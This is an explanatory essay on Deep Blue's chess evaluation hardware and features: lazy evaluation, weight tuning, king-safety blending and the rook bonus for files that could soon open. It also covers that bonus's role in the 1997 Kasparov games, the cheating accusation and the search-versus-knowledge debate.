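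More search does not solve this problem. The extra pawn is usually still there 12 plies later, so a program without built-in knowledge of these endings keeps counting it as an advantage.

The team added the missing knowledge in software, a fix Campbell and colleagues call a "band-aid". It slowed the whole system and caused numerous anomalies where the software handed the search over to the hardware. They do not describe these anomalies, but one could arise when the machine is a pawn ahead and an exchange of pieces would leave bishops of opposite colours. If the exchange comes early enough in the search for the software to detect it, the score drops from +1 to perhaps +0.2. If it comes a few plies later, on the hardware side, the score stays at +1. The machine could then keep the higher score by delaying the exchange, just as White moved its rook away in Berliner's example.

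The team used the patch anyway because it thought the missing features were important enough to justify the drawbacks. Hsu and colleagues concluded that they had to fill long-range gaps in chess knowledge in the hardware. Deep Blue's chip had a set of reductions for endings with bishops of opposite colours, and a bonus for one of the main exceptions, in which the stronger side has two passed pawns so far apart that the defender struggles to stop both.

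### Fast and slow evaluation

The chip evaluated a position in up to two stages, a more elaborate version of the lazy evaluation in Chess 0.5. The fast evaluation took one clock cycle, or 40 to 50 billionths of a second. It covered the largest terms that were easy to compute, mainly piece values adjusted for the squares the pieces stood on. It also checked a few endgame conditions, such as whether a passed pawn could outrun the enemy king. The slow evaluation scanned the board one file at a time and took 11 cycles. It covered most of what players would call positional judgement, including king safety, pawn structure, control of squares and trapped pieces.

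The chip could often skip the slow evaluation because a search that tries every move, including the bad ones, reaches many lopsided positions. Hsu found that after a 12-ply search of this kind, 60 to 90 percent of positions are off balance by more than a pawn. At realistic depths, only about 15 percent of positions needed the slow evaluation. It therefore took an average of at most 0.15 × 11 ≈ 1.7 of the roughly 10 cycles the chip spent on each position.

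Hsu used a running estimate to narrow the safety margin that lazy evaluation needs. The chip kept a smoothed average of its recent slow evaluations to predict the next one, since neighbouring positions in a search tend to be similar. If recent values were around +60 centipawns, for example, the margin only had to cover departures from +60. The chip switched lazy evaluation off in unusual positions, such as those with very few pieces left, where one side can be a whole piece ahead and still only draw.

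### What the 8,000 features were

The evaluation function had 8,150 adjustable parameters. Of these, 54 were registers, most of which held the value of a single situation, such as having both bishops. The other 8,096 were table entries. The chip detected several facts about part of the position and looked up the value of that combination in a table.

GNU Chess, for example, deducted 12 points for doubled pawns unless they were also isolated. Deep Blue had a table of 80 penalties for each colour. The penalty depended on whether the pawns were doubled or tripled, whether they were backward, whether an enemy pawn faced them, how close they were to the centre and how well other pawns supported them. A doubled pawn that was also isolated and backward had one penalty in this table, which avoided some of the double counting in the GNU Chess rules, and the team could change that penalty without affecting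 other pawns. But someone had to choose up to 80 numbers instead of the one in GNU Chess.

The total of 8,000 features overstates how much chess knowledge the chip had. Mobility accounts for 1,024 of the table entries, enough for 16 levels of control on each of the 64 squares. Another 1,024 give the value of each type of piece on each square, and most chess programs already had a table like that. Some entries describe impossible positions, such as pawns on the first rank. Campbell said that perhaps half of the features came up often and the rest were rare, according to a newsgroup report by brucemo (1997), *Murray Campbell lecture at University of Washington*.

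Campbell and colleagues also counted groups of features, which is probably closer to what a player would mean by chess knowledge:

| Machine | Chess processors | Positions per second | Feature groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deep Thought (1988) | 2–6 | 0.7–2 million | 4 |
| Deep Thought 2 (1991) | 14–24 | 4–7 million | 4 |
| Deep Blue (1996) | 216 | 50–100 million | 32 |
| Deep Blue (1997) | 480 | 100–200 million | 38 |

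By this measure, most of the growth came before the match that Deep Blue lost. But the count does not include improvements within a group, and the team significantly reworked several groups for 1997, including mobility and king safety.

### Setting the weights

Before each search, a program called the evaluation function generator calculated the weights for the position on the board and sent them to the chips. The static weights stayed fixed during the search, while the chips rescaled the dynamic ones, including those for king safety, passed pawns and pawn defects, according to the pieces left in each position. Berliner had proposed much the same two options for his multipliers.

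As an invented example, suppose Deep Blue's king is less safe than its opponent's, which lowers its evaluation by 80 points with all the pieces on the board. If the scaling table halves the importance of king safety once the queens are gone, exchanging queens raises the evaluation by 40 points. Campbell and colleagues confirm that the scaling encouraged the machine to exchange pieces when its king was less safe, which human defenders also do.

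Static weights could not adapt during a search. If the queens were traded, the chips went on using values chosen for a position with queens. The team wanted to rerun the generator after such changes, but that took too long, and sending only some of the weights seemed too complicated.

Campbell and colleagues call the 8,000 features an "embarrassment of riches" because their values were so difficult to set relative to one another. Detecting a gain of 5 Elo points takes about 12,000 games, so testing each of the 8,150 parameters once would take almost 100 million games. Parameters for rare situations would need more, since they would not affect most games.

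The generator made the task manageable by setting related weights together. The GNU Chess penalties for isolated pawns, which are 12, 14, 16 and 20 points from the edge of the board to the centre, show how this can work. A programmer could replace them with a rule that starts at 12 and adds 2 for each file closer to the centre, which gives 12, 14, 16 and 18. That leaves two numbers to choose instead of four, but makes the penalty for central pawns 2 points too small. In a table with hundreds of entries, such a rule saves far more work, but a bad rule also makes more of the weights wrong.

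In the Computer History Museum's *Oral History of Feng-Hsiung Hsu* (2005), Hsu said that the software had about 3,000 terms, which the team expressed as curves. *Some facts about Deep Thought / Deep Blue* (Malkamaki, 2001), a collection of excerpts from articles and posts, notes that the team set most of the terms by hand, using tools that visualized the evaluation.

The hardware also limited how large the weights could be. Shortly before the 1997 match, the team raised the king-safety weights beyond the range Hsu had designed for, based on results from an automatic tuning method. Every sufficiently exposed king then received the same maximum penalty, even when one position was worse than another. Hsu blamed this for an ugly decision in the first game, which Deep Blue lost.

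### King safety before castling

Castling moves the king two squares towards a rook and places that rook on the king's other side. Players usually castle early, to get the king out of the centre. Until then, the king's current square is a poor guide to its safety, because the king will probably leave soon. The pawns on the side where it is likely to go may matter more than the ones around it now.

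Deep Blue's chip therefore calculated three king-safety scores, one for castling on the king's side, one for castling on the queen's side and one for staying in the centre. Each took account of the types of pieces attacking, the state of the pawn shelter, any advancing enemy pawns and control of the squares and lines around the king. The chip then combined them:

king safety = w₁ × (king's side) + w₂ × (queen's side) + w₃ × (centre)

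The weights w₁, w₂ and w₃ depended on how easy it was to castle and how the three destinations ranked for safety. Hsu gives no figures, so the ones below are invented. Suppose White would score −20 after castling kingside, −60 after castling queenside and −90 with the king in the centre. White cannot castle kingside yet because a bishop stands between the king and the rook.

| Position | w₁, w₂, w₃ | Calculation | King safety |
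|---|---|---|---|
| Bishop in the way | 0.6, 0.1, 0.3 | −12 − 6 − 27 | −45 |
| Bishop moved out | 0.8, 0.1, 0.1 | −16 − 6 − 9 | −31 |
| After castling | 1, 0, 0 | −20 | −20 |

Moving the bishop gains 14 points, even though no rule mentions the bishop, and castling gains another 11. If the program scored only the king's current square, it would gain nothing for moving the bishop and 70 points for castling, the kind of sudden step Berliner warned about. It might then give up more than half a pawn to castle one move earlier.

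Now suppose that White, with the bishop still in the way, pushes a pawn that would have sheltered the castled king, and the king's-side score drops from −20 to −60. With the same weights, king safety falls by 0.6 × 40 = 24 points before the king has moved. In practice the weights would also shift, because the king's side is no longer clearly the safest place. A chess teacher can tell a pupil not to weaken the side where the king is going to castle, but the chip needed three full king-safety calculations and a formula for combining them.

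### One slowed chip against commercial programs

A hardware bug led to the team's most striking evidence for its evaluation function. In early 1997, Hsu writes, the bug and a reduced clock speed limited a single chip to 7 to 14 percent of its normal speed, about as fast as the fastest commercial chess program on a 180 MHz Pentium Pro PC. While debugging, the team played the chip against two of the top commercial programs, and it won all 10 games. Hsu concluded, with about 95 percent confidence, that the chip was at least 200 points stronger than the programs.

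The arithmetic is correct. The expected score with a 200-point lead is 76 percent, so without draws the chance of winning 10 games in a row is 0.76¹⁰, or about 6 percent. A chip with a smaller lead would do it less often. The result is more impressive if draws are included, because a player who wins 65 percent of games and draws 22 percent also scores 76 percent but would win 10 in a row only about 1 percent of the time.

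But this only shows that the chip was stronger under the test conditions, and accounts of those conditions differ. According to the newsgroup report, Campbell said the chip ran at 2 million positions a second, with some search extensions turned off. The commercial programs ran on much slower Pentium 90 PCs, and each side had 10 to 30 minutes for the game. In the same discussion, Hyatt quoted a message from Hsu saying the chip had run at about a tenth of its normal speed, which made it about as fast as the PC programs. If Campbell's version is right, the chip was far faster than its opponents, and the match is weak evidence about the quality of its evaluation.

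Hsu's version seems more likely because his article is more specific and explains why the chip was slow. In *Deep Blue chip talk*, Fotland (1998) also reports Hsu as saying that the chip ran 5 to 10 times slower than usual. Even at 7 to 14 percent of normal speed, the chip would have searched 140,000 to 350,000 positions a second, while Hyatt thought that Rebel, one of the opponents, could only get near 100,000 on a Pentium Pro. Hsu and colleagues cite tests with Belle in which doubling the speed added close to 100 rating points. A speed advantage could therefore explain a good part of a 200-point lead, although these speeds are only roughly comparable because programs count positions differently.

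The searches also differed. Deep Blue's quiescence search included some checks and escapes from check, while the commercial programs had their own ways of extending and cutting off lines. A better test of the evaluation would have been to play the chip against a copy of itself with most of the positional weights set to zero. This should have been possible because the weights were adjustable, but Hsu does not report such a match.

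The 10 games also can't be treated as 10 independent pieces of evidence. Hsu wrote that the chips had repeatedly exploited serious positional weaknesses in the commercial programs, and that the resulting rating had "no bearing on the real playing strength". In the extreme case, if one weakness in each program decided all its games, there would be only two independent results, and a chip with a 200-point lead would win both 0.76² ≈ 58 percent of the time. Kasparov would have noticed such a weakness and stopped playing into it.

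The team played another 30 games against commercial programs, which brought the total score to 38–2. Some of these games used Deep Blue Jr., a version with up to 24 chips and a much larger speed advantage, so those games are even weaker evidence about the evaluation.

Deep Blue Jr.'s matches against grandmasters are more relevant. It had 24 chips in both years, and each new chip was only about 25 percent faster than the old one, which is worth roughly 30 points by the Belle figure. In 1996 it scored 2.5 out of 6 against three grandmasters, including the two losses to Benjamin. In 1997 it scored 3 out of 4 against two others. Relative to its opponents, it improved by about 250 points, far more than the extra speed would explain. But the opponents were different, and with so few games the standard error is about 180 points, so the result is consistent with anything from almost no gain from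 the new evaluation to a large one.

### Whether search or knowledge won in 1997

The computer scientist Rich Sutton argued in *The Bitter Lesson* (2019) that AI methods which use ever more computation eventually beat methods that build in human knowledge, and he gave the match as his first example. In his account, the methods that defeated Kasparov relied on "massive, deep search", which dismayed researchers who had tried to use human understanding of chess.

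This does not fit well with how the team spent the year before the match. Campbell and colleagues write that they found the machine's searching ability acceptable after 1996 and spent "the vast majority" of their time designing, testing and tuning the new evaluation function. They hardly touched the code that divided the search among the processors, although they estimated its efficiency at only 8 to 12 percent. Hsu thought that more software work could have made the system two to four times faster, a gain of 100 to 200 points by the Belle figure. Fotland reports that in 1998 Hsu called the evaluation function the key to success.

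Considerable evidence still supports Sutton's reading. The project began as an attempt to gain speed, and in 1995 the team was still estimating its chances mainly by speed. Kasparov had beaten Deep Thought in 1989 with a rating lead of about 350 points, and Hsu and colleagues added 200 to allow for his preparation. Each extra ply of search was worth about 200 points, so the machine needed almost three more. Each ply required about six times the speed, so the machine had to go from Deep Thought's 700,000 positions a second to at least 150 million. Two years later Deep Blue averaged 126 million and narrowly won, so the estimate was close even though it left out the evaluation function.

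That agreement may be partly luck, because the estimate assumed that each ply would keep adding 200 points. Thompson's tests with Belle had suggested that the gains shrink beyond eight plies. Later machines did better than those tests predicted, and Hsu and colleagues suggested that deep searchers might need different chess knowledge. Even so, Hsu described search speed as apparently necessary, though perhaps not sufficient, in his slides for a 1998 talk, *Designing a Single Chip Chess Grandmaster While Knowing Nothing About Chess*. He rated one full-speed chip with the complete evaluation function as a strong grandmaster, still well short of Kasparov.

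The two matches against Kasparov are too short to show how much the evaluation chip added to Deep Blue's strength. Deep Blue scored 2 out of 6 in 1996 and 3.5 out of 6 in 1997, an improvement of about 180 Elo points. Doubling the speed would account for perhaps 100 of those points, leaving about 80 for the evaluation and other changes. However, the standard error of the difference is about 160 points, so even the total improvement is uncertain.

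In *Kasparov versus Deep Blue*, Schaeffer and Plaat thought that the biggest advances were in the evaluation function, but warned that six games were a small sample. Kasparov's approach also changed, and they thought he had played the better chess but prepared poorly and chosen openings that did not suit him.

Search speed and chess knowledge may not each deserve a fixed share of the credit for Deep Blue's strength. Hsu said in 2005 that he had started with an interest only in speed, and that trying to beat Kasparov had convinced him of the need for chess knowledge. He thought that the two reinforced each other. A feature identifies a position worth aiming for, and a deeper search can find a way to reach it from more moves away. If so, the same 8,000 features would have added less strength on a slower machine, and the same speed would have added less with Deep Thought 2's evaluation. Michael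 Nielsen, who replied to Sutton as a self-described non-expert, called Deep Blue a hybrid of search and expert knowledge. He guessed that in 1997 it would have easily beaten a system built like AlphaZero, a much later program that taught itself chess from the rules alone.

Sutton's argument is mainly about the long run, and he accepts that built-in knowledge always helps in the short term. He also says that time spent on knowledge is time not spent on computation. The Deep Blue team faced this trade-off, and in its last year it chose knowledge. The 1997 match therefore does not contradict his prediction about the long run, but it is a poor example of search defeating human knowledge because the winning machine relied heavily on both.

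## Deep Blue and rooks on files that were not yet open

One feature of Deep Blue's 1997 evaluation function began with a remark by grandmaster Joel Benjamin, was built into a circuit, and later played a part in a famous game. Benjamin had noticed that the machine kept exchanging pawns too early. *What Deep Blue Learned From Grandmasters* (1997), a New York Times article published a week after the match, gives his explanation. Whenever a pawn exchange could open a file for a rook, Deep Blue made the exchange sooner than was strategically correct, because its formula gave the rook points for standing on an open file but none for standing on a file that was about to open. Benjamin thought the rook deserved some of those points in advance.

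Players call a pawn that can capture an enemy pawn a lever, because the exchange may pry the position open. A file is potentially open if a pawn still blocks it but an exchange could remove that pawn. In describing the feature, Benjamin wrote of "levers" and Hsu spoke of an "option" that one player has and the other lacks, but neither used the phrase "potentially open".

### Benjamin's take-back games

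Chabris reported in *The Last Human Champion?* that Benjamin had been the team's full-time consultant during the 1996 match and for two months before it. He rejoined full-time in August 1996 and played position after position against Deep Blue, looking for situations it misjudged. Hsu said in the Computer History Museum interview that Benjamin called this "take-back chess". Benjamin tried to trick the machine and could take back his own moves when a trick failed. He could then try again from the same position and work out which of the machine's moves had been the bad one. According to Sadler's *Deep Blue rediscovered* (2024), the team wrote visualization software to help him analyse positions with Deep Blue Jr.

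In these games, Benjamin could find a type of position that the program misjudged from a single example. A long test match might show that one version was stronger than another, but not what either version misjudged. He still couldn't tell from one position whether the program should give the rook 5 points or 15.

Benjamin wrote his observations in notebooks, and Joe Hoane, one of the team's programmers, had to turn them into code. Hoane called this "a problem of articulation". For the rook, he needed to know which pawns counted as levers, which side should benefit and what to do if the enemy had a rook on the same file. Benjamin's remark didn't settle any of these questions, although he could presumably have answered them for any particular position.

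The team had also tried to avoid this work by adapting Flash, a program that detects similarities in genetic patterns, so that Deep Blue could recognise a position resembling one from a grandmaster's game and apply the same reasoning. The attempt failed because a difference on a single square can change everything in chess, which Hoane called "just too chaotic", and the team could not define what made two positions similar. It therefore had to add chess knowledge one rule at a time.

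### Why Deep Blue was in a hurry

Hsu recalled that Benjamin showed him the problem with open files. Even beginners' books tell players to put a rook on an open file, and a second rook behind it if they can. But the opponent can often bring a rook to the same file, and after the players exchange rooks, occupying the file no longer means much. Benjamin said that it is sometimes better to keep the file closed, pile up pieces behind the pawn and open the file at the best moment. This works if the opponent can't open it first.

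Hsu was surprised and said that chess players don't usually talk about this. They do talk about "keeping the tension", which means not rushing an exchange that will still be available later, but this general advice leaves the player to judge when to stop waiting.

More search doesn't easily solve the problem. Suppose an open file is worth 20 points. The program gets the same 20 points whether it exchanges pawns now or five moves later, as long as the exchange falls within its search, so waiting earns nothing extra. Waiting may even score lower if the opponent could use the delay to close the file or bring up a rook. The benefits of waiting may also lie too far ahead for the search to reach. Deep Blue's ordinary search reached about 12 plies, or six moves by each side, and a player can spend longer than that preparing to open a file.

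In *IBM's deep blue chess grandmaster chips*, Hsu (1999) explained that computers optimise exactly what their programmers tell them to, which sometimes leads to strange behaviour that human players don't show. The team therefore had to add knowledge that chess books do not cover. An author who recommends open files, for example, has little need to warn readers against opening one just to collect a bonus.

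Hsu recalled that one term for open files performed very badly when the team tried to match grandmasters' moves. The team found that the value of controlling a file also depends on where the rooks can penetrate the enemy position, so a rook gains little from controlling a file if it has nowhere to go on it.

### A table with 192 entries

Hsu was still designing the new chip when Benjamin raised his point, so the team could build the idea into the hardware.

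The result was part of a table that Campbell and colleagues call "rooks on files". The chip used five facts to look up an entry:

| Fact | What it describes | Possible values |
|---|---|---|
| Unopposed | whether the rook has the file to itself | 2 |
| Blockage | how far something blocks the rook's way | 4 |
| Semi-open | whether the file is free of the player's own pawns | 2 |
| Rook count | how many rooks are involved | 3 |
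| Centrality | how close the file is to the middle of the board | 4 |

The table has 2 × 4 × 2 × 3 × 4 = 192 entries, one for each combination. In binary, the first and third facts need one bit each and the other three need two each, for a total of eight. Eight bits can distinguish 256 cases, but only 192 are used because the rook count has three possible values rather than four. Centrality needs only four values because the eight files form mirror-image pairs, from a and h at the edges to d and e in the centre.

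GNU Chess gave a rook a bonus of 10 points on a semi-open file and 14 on an open one. Deep Blue's team could give two rooks on an unopposed central file a combined value that need not be twice the value of one. The team could also make an opposed rook worth much less, since the opponent may be about to exchange it.

An ordinary pawn blocks the rook behind it. Following Benjamin's observation, Deep Blue treats a pawn that can lever as "semi-transparent" and gives the rook behind it about half the value it would have on an unblocked file. To recognise such a pawn on the a-file, the circuit must also check the b-file for an enemy pawn that the a-pawn could capture.

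This replaces Benjamin's judgement with a condition that a circuit can test, which is whether the capture is possible. It doesn't test whether the capture would be good. If a pawn can lever, the rook still gets its half value even when the exchange would leave the pawn's owner with a weak pawn or open the file for the wrong side. The search or the other features have to account for those drawbacks.

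### What half the value changes

Suppose a rook earns 20 points for standing on an open file, and the opponent has no rook there. (The numbers in this example are invented.) Under the old rule, the rook earned nothing while its own pawn blocked the file, so exchanging the pawn raised the score by 20. Under the new rule, the rook already earns 10 points before the exchange, so the exchange adds only 10.

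Suppose White can either exchange pawns or move a knight to a better square, which is worth 12 points. The old rule scores the exchange at 20 and the knight move at 12, so White exchanges. Under the new rule, the knight move scores 12 + 10 = 22 because the rook keeps its half value, so White moves the knight first. But the new rule only halves the gain from exchanging, from 20 points to 10, so if the better square is worth 8 points, the knight move scores 18 and White still exchanges at once.

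If the rook had earned the full 20 points behind its pawn, opening the file would have added nothing to the score, and the program might never have done it. A grandmaster would decide when to open the file by asking which side benefits more from waiting another move. The chip awarded roughly the same fraction of the points every time and relied on the search to find the right moment.

The rule makes more difference if the opponent also has a rook on the file. Assume that each rook earns 20 points when the file opens, and that Black's rook is behind a pawn that cannot lever, so it earns nothing until then. White's points minus Black's change as follows when White opens the file:

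| Rooks on the file | Old rule | New rule |
|---|---|---|
| One white, none black | 0 → 20 | 10 → 20 |
| One white, one black | 0 → 0 | 10 → 0 |
| Two white, one black | 0 → 20 | 20 → 20 |

With one rook each, opening the file now lowers White's score by 10 points. Bringing a second white rook to the closed file adds 10, whereas under the old rule it added nothing until the file opened. Once both rooks are in place, White can open the file without losing points. White therefore has a reason to double the rooks first and exchange pawns afterwards, as Benjamin wanted. The old rule would have rewarded exchanging as soon as the second rook arrived, but White can now wait until something else makes the exchange worthwhile.

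The real table did not have to follow this simple sum, because it accounted for the number of rooks and whether they were opposed. The calculation shows why the table needed those facts, because without them the program could not distinguish a file it was ready to open from one where the opponent would immediately exchange rooks.

### The a-file in the second game of 1997

Deep Blue carried out a plan much like this in the second game of its 1997 match against Kasparov. Sadler quotes Kasparov later explaining that he had wanted quiet positions in which Deep Blue's tactical abilities would not decide the game. He won the first game this way, and in the second he again chose a closed position, in which the pawns block each other and neither side can attack quickly. Benjamin had spent much of his time making Deep Blue play such positions.

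Chessprogramming wiki's *Kasparov versus Deep Blue 1997* gives the moves. On move 19, Deep Blue, playing White, advanced a pawn to a4 (19.a4), where it could capture Black's pawn on b5. If Black recaptured with the pawn on a6, the a-file would be open, with no pawns left on it.

Only White had the option that Hsu described. Kasparov could not open the file for his own rook by capturing on a4 with his b5 pawn, because his other pawn would still be on a6, in front of the rook on a8.

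Deep Blue could have exchanged pawns on move 20. Each side then had one rook on the a-file, and in the example above, White loses 10 points by opening the file in that situation. Instead, Deep Blue moved its first rook up to a3 on move 24 and brought the second to a1 on move 25. It then waited another ten moves before exchanging pawns with 36.axb5. It had passed up the exchange on 16 moves, far more than the six moves a side its ordinary search could cover, so it can't have planned the whole manoeuvre by calculation when it played 19.a4.

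A database of grandmaster games gave Deep Blue some help with the first step by adding a bonus of nine hundredths of a pawn to 19.a4. Kasparov's reply led to a position that was not in the database, so Deep Blue had to find the rook moves without it.

Kasparov recaptured with 36...axb5 (the dots mean that Black made the move), which opened the file. On his next move, he exchanged one pair of rooks on a2. Hsu had said that this reply could make occupying an open file pointless, but Deep Blue recaptured with its queen and still had a rook on the file, while Kasparov's remaining rook was on c8. Deep Blue's queen entered Black's position at a7 on move 39, and its rook gave check from a8 on move 41.

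Hsu thought the new bonus had "very big" effects. He said Kasparov had to defend for the whole game because Deep Blue could open the file at any time, and that this drained him psychologically. Benjamin (2007) made a narrower claim in a magazine column ten years later. He thought the commercial programs of 1997 would not have played a number of Deep Blue's moves, especially the ones that built up the rooks on the a-file before opening it.

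Both men had worked on the machine, but neither reported what it would have played with the half value switched off. The bonus may not have decided every move. White had more space, and the mobility features may also have favoured the rook moves. But the machine repeatedly declined to open the file, which is the opposite of the fault Benjamin had found in the laboratory, so the correction probably had something to do with it.

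### Kasparov's suspicion

The moves that upset Kasparov most came when the file opened. On move 36, Deep Blue could have played its queen to b6 and gone after Black's weak pawns. *Deep Blue's cheating move* (Silver, 2015) quotes grandmaster John Nunn's analysis that this line wins two pawns but lets Black get considerable counterplay by advancing a pawn to e4. Programs of the time were notorious for taking material, and Nunn noted that most of them, including Fritz and Hiarcs, took the pawns. Deep Blue instead played 36.axb5 and then 37.Be4, putting a bishop on the square that Black's pawn needed.

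Kasparov suspected that a strong human player had intervened. "I have to imagine human interference, or I want to see an explanation," he told the New York Times. Benjamin's account of the rook bonus, in the same article, helps explain why Deep Blue kept the file closed for so long, but not why it declined two pawns on move 36. A bonus of 10 or 20 points for a rook is small compared with the 200 points that two pawns are worth. Either the search found enough of Black's counterplay to lower the score of the queen move, or other features outweighed the material.

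There is good evidence against the accusation. Chabris (2002) writes in *A Match for All Seasons* that he was in the Deep Blue control room for the entire match and saw no human intervention. IBM agreed during the match to print and seal the logs of the machine's calculations, and later put them on its website. Benjamin commented under Silver's article that IBM had given him copies in 1997. Another reader quoted Benjamin as saying that the logs show each move as the machine's preferred line just before the machine played it. That reader objected that IBM could have altered the logs before printing them. This is possible in principle, but it is not evidence that IBM did so.

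The end of the game is less useful as evidence of whether a grandmaster was helping Deep Blue. The machine's last move, 45.Ra6, was a mistake that would have let Kasparov force a draw by checking the king repeatedly, but he resigned instead. According to Chabris, nobody at the time realised how complicated the position was, so a human helper could have made the same mistake.

### What other programs would have played

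If ordinary programs choose the same moves as Deep Blue, those moves don't require a human. Frederick Friedel, Kasparov's computer adviser, tested this in 1997 with Fritz, which he described as 1,000 times less powerful than Deep Blue. Fritz found 80 percent of Deep Blue's moves in the match within a minute or so and most of the others after six to eight hours. It never found a handful, perhaps 1 percent, even after he and Kasparov gave it substantial clues. Deep Blue made about 260 moves, so 1 percent is two or three.

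Friedel's figures only partly support his conclusion that the secret was the programming, "not the 200 million positions per second". Fritz eventually found most of the moves it had missed when it had far more time, which suggests that Deep Blue's speed was one reason it could find them within minutes. The best evidence for special chess knowledge is the last 1 percent of moves, which the article does not identify.

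In 2007, a reader named Wolff Morrow wrote to Benjamin after running the second game through Fritz 10, a newer version of the same program. It chose a different move from Deep Blue on only three of the 45 moves: 26.f4, 36.axb5 and the mistaken 45.Ra6. All the programs Morrow tried found 37.Be4 instantly, although people had thought only a human could play it. Fritz 10 therefore also chose the moves that doubled the rooks on the a-file, which Benjamin thought the commercial programs of 1997 would have missed. He said programmers had learned from Deep Blue. Ten years of faster computers and better search could also explain at least some of the change.

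By 2015, leading programs no longer disagreed over move 36. Silver found that Houdini 4, Stockfish 6 and Komodo 8 all chose 36.axb5, after which Komodo scored White's position at +0.84 pawns. But Komodo also rated the queen move to b6 as strong if White followed it with the bishop move to e4 instead of grabbing pawns. Deep Blue had therefore avoided a trap, but its plan was not the only one that won.

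These tests show that a machine could have chosen the moves. They are weaker evidence of how good Deep Blue's plan was, because Fritz 10 and the other programs only had to pick the next move in positions that Deep Blue had already reached. A program that picks the same rook move in each of those positions might have exchanged pawns on move 20 if it had played the whole game. Many of the 45 moves were also standard opening moves or obvious recaptures, which any program would match.

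### The lever on move 26

The most interesting disagreement was over 26.f4. Immediately after doubling its rooks on the a-file, Deep Blue advanced a pawn on the other side of the board. The pawn could capture Black's pawn on e5, so it was another lever. Morrow recalled that the grandmaster Yasser Seirawan had described the move as "simply superb". He guessed that Deep Blue had a parameter that scored such pawn advances much higher than other programs did.

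Benjamin largely confirmed this. He wrote that 26.f4 resulted from his laboratory work, where he had tried to get Deep Blue to use levers in closed positions. He added that the team "may have set the value for levers unusually high" to make sure Deep Blue would play them.

The half value for rooks can't explain the move by itself, since both of White's rooks were on the a-file, not behind the f-pawn. The lever must have earned points in some other way, or the search must have found that it led to positions that scored well. Deep Blue released the tension on the next move by capturing on e5, and after Kasparov recaptured with his d-pawn, White had a passed pawn on d5. Waiting was less attractive here than on the a-file, where White lost nothing by it. Black could have captured on f4, which would have freed e5 for a knight that no white pawn could drive away.

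An inflated weight can still produce a good move. If Deep Blue ignored levers in closed positions, too high a value would at least make it play them, and in this game the lever suited the position. In other games, the same weight might make the machine push a pawn it should have left alone.

The fourth game may contain an example. Silver (2014), in *Komodo 8*, compares the machine's logs with Nunn's notes and Komodo's analysis. On move 24, Deep Blue spent more than nine minutes before playing a pawn to b4, in front of its own king. Its expected line in the logs already included b5 and a pawn exchange on c6. It played 26.b5 two moves later and exchanged pawns on move 28, which opened the b-file with its king still on b1. Nunn called the first advance "very ugly" and thought that both advances weakened the king.

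A lever bonus set too high would encourage this kind of play, but so would too low a penalty for an exposed king. Komodo 8's analysis supported the move to b4 but not 26.b5. The engine preferred a knight move, after which it rated White slightly better. The game ended in a draw.

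## What grandmasters knew but could not state as rules

Frederick Friedel, Kasparov's computer adviser, once showed the grandmaster Walter Browne a position in which both sides had the same number of pawns and pieces and controlled the same number of squares. Browne said White was winning because White controlled more space. When Friedel pointed out that both sides controlled the same number of squares, Browne answered that some of them didn't count because they weren't important. Two years later Friedel showed the position to Max Euwe, the former world champion. Euwe also said White controlled more squares, and when Friedel counted them for him, Euwe gave the same answer as Browne.

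Friedel told this story in *What Deep Blue Learned From Grandmasters* to show that some chess knowledge is too subtle to program. The article doesn't give the position, so readers can't check the verdict. It also links the story to the development of Fritz, which can't be right because Euwe died in 1981, years before Fritz existed. Still, two strong players gave the same verdict for the same reason, so they were probably seeing something real. Their first explanation was wrong as stated, and their second left Friedel wondering how to tell an important square from an unimportant one.

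### Counting squares and weighting them

The obvious repair is to give each square a weight for its importance:

space = w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + … + w₆₄c₆₄

Here c is +1 if White controls the square, −1 if Black does and 0 if neither does, and w is the square's weight. If every weight is 1, the formula gives Friedel's count, which came to zero.

As an invented example, suppose each side controls 20 squares, with six of White's and three of Black's in the centre. If central squares count double, White gets 6 × 2 + 14 = 26 points and Black gets 3 × 2 + 17 = 23. White's 3-point lead agrees with Browne and Euwe, who said White was ahead. Deep Blue's mobility table could express a rule like this because it had separate values for each of the 64 squares.

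But if the pawns in the centre block each other, neither side can do much there. Play moves to the sides of the board, and the squares there should count double instead. If the players control as many squares in each area as before, White gets 6 + 14 × 2 = 34 points and Black gets 3 + 17 × 2 = 37, so Black is now ahead.

A programmer can add a condition for blocked centres, but the same difficulty arises in the next case. For example, the square d5 is often valuable to White if a knight can settle there, which requires that no black pawn can attack it from c6 or e6. A program can check that easily, but the knight also needs a route to d5 and something useful to do there, and Black must not be able to exchange it on good terms. The square's importance therefore depends on each side's plans, and judging those plans is much of what the evaluation function was supposed to do.

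If the knight can reach d5 and win a pawn within the search depth, the search will find the extra pawn and the program needs no special value for d5. That value matters when the plan takes longer. Benjamin's point about rooks was easier to program because the main condition, whether one pawn can capture another, is visible on the board.

### Why similar positions were hard to find

The Deep Blue team's failed attempt to match positions with Flash ran into much the same problem, because measuring similarity also requires specifying which differences are important.

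A program can't reliably judge how similar two positions are by counting the squares on which they match. Suppose Black's king is on g8 behind pawns on f7, g7 and h7, and White can put a rook on e8. The rook move is checkmate if Black can't capture the rook or block the check. If the h-pawn is on h6 instead, the king can usually escape to h7. These positions differ on only two squares, but White wins at once in the first and may gain nothing in the second. Two other positions may differ on a dozen squares and still require the same plan because their pawns are on the same squares.

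Horgan interviewed the Deep Blue team three weeks after its 1996 loss for *The Deep Blue Team Plots Its Next Move*. Joe Hoane, who had to turn Benjamin's notes into code, said that techniques for mimicking human judgement had "failed miserably" and that "we still don't know how to do that at all." Campbell agreed that people could do some things the team had not managed to reduce to computation.

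Hoane's verdict applies to programs that try to judge as people do. It may not apply to adding features to a program that searches, which is how the team improved Deep Blue over the next year. Mikhail Botvinnik, an electrical engineer who was world chess champion for most of the period from 1948 to 1963, made one of the best-known attempts to imitate human judgment. His program, Pioneer, used general principles of chess to ignore most possible moves. Friedel (2019), in *The Adventure of Chess Programming (Part 2)*, writes that Pioneer was far weaker than Kaissa, a Soviet program that examined every move and became the first computer world champion in 1974.

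Pioneer's failure suggests that the difficulty was more than poor communication between chess players and programmers, since Botvinnik was a great player who knew a good deal about engineering. The failure doesn't show that his principles were wrong, because his team also lacked adequate computers.

### What masters see in a few seconds

Between 1938 and 1943, Adriaan de Groot gave chess players unfamiliar positions from real games and asked them to think aloud while they chose a move. His subjects included two world champions, Alekhine and Euwe. According to *Thought and Choice in Chess* (de Groot, 1978), the masters chose better moves than the weaker players but did not calculate deeper, although he had expected both. The weaker players spent much of their time analysing bad moves that the masters hardly considered.

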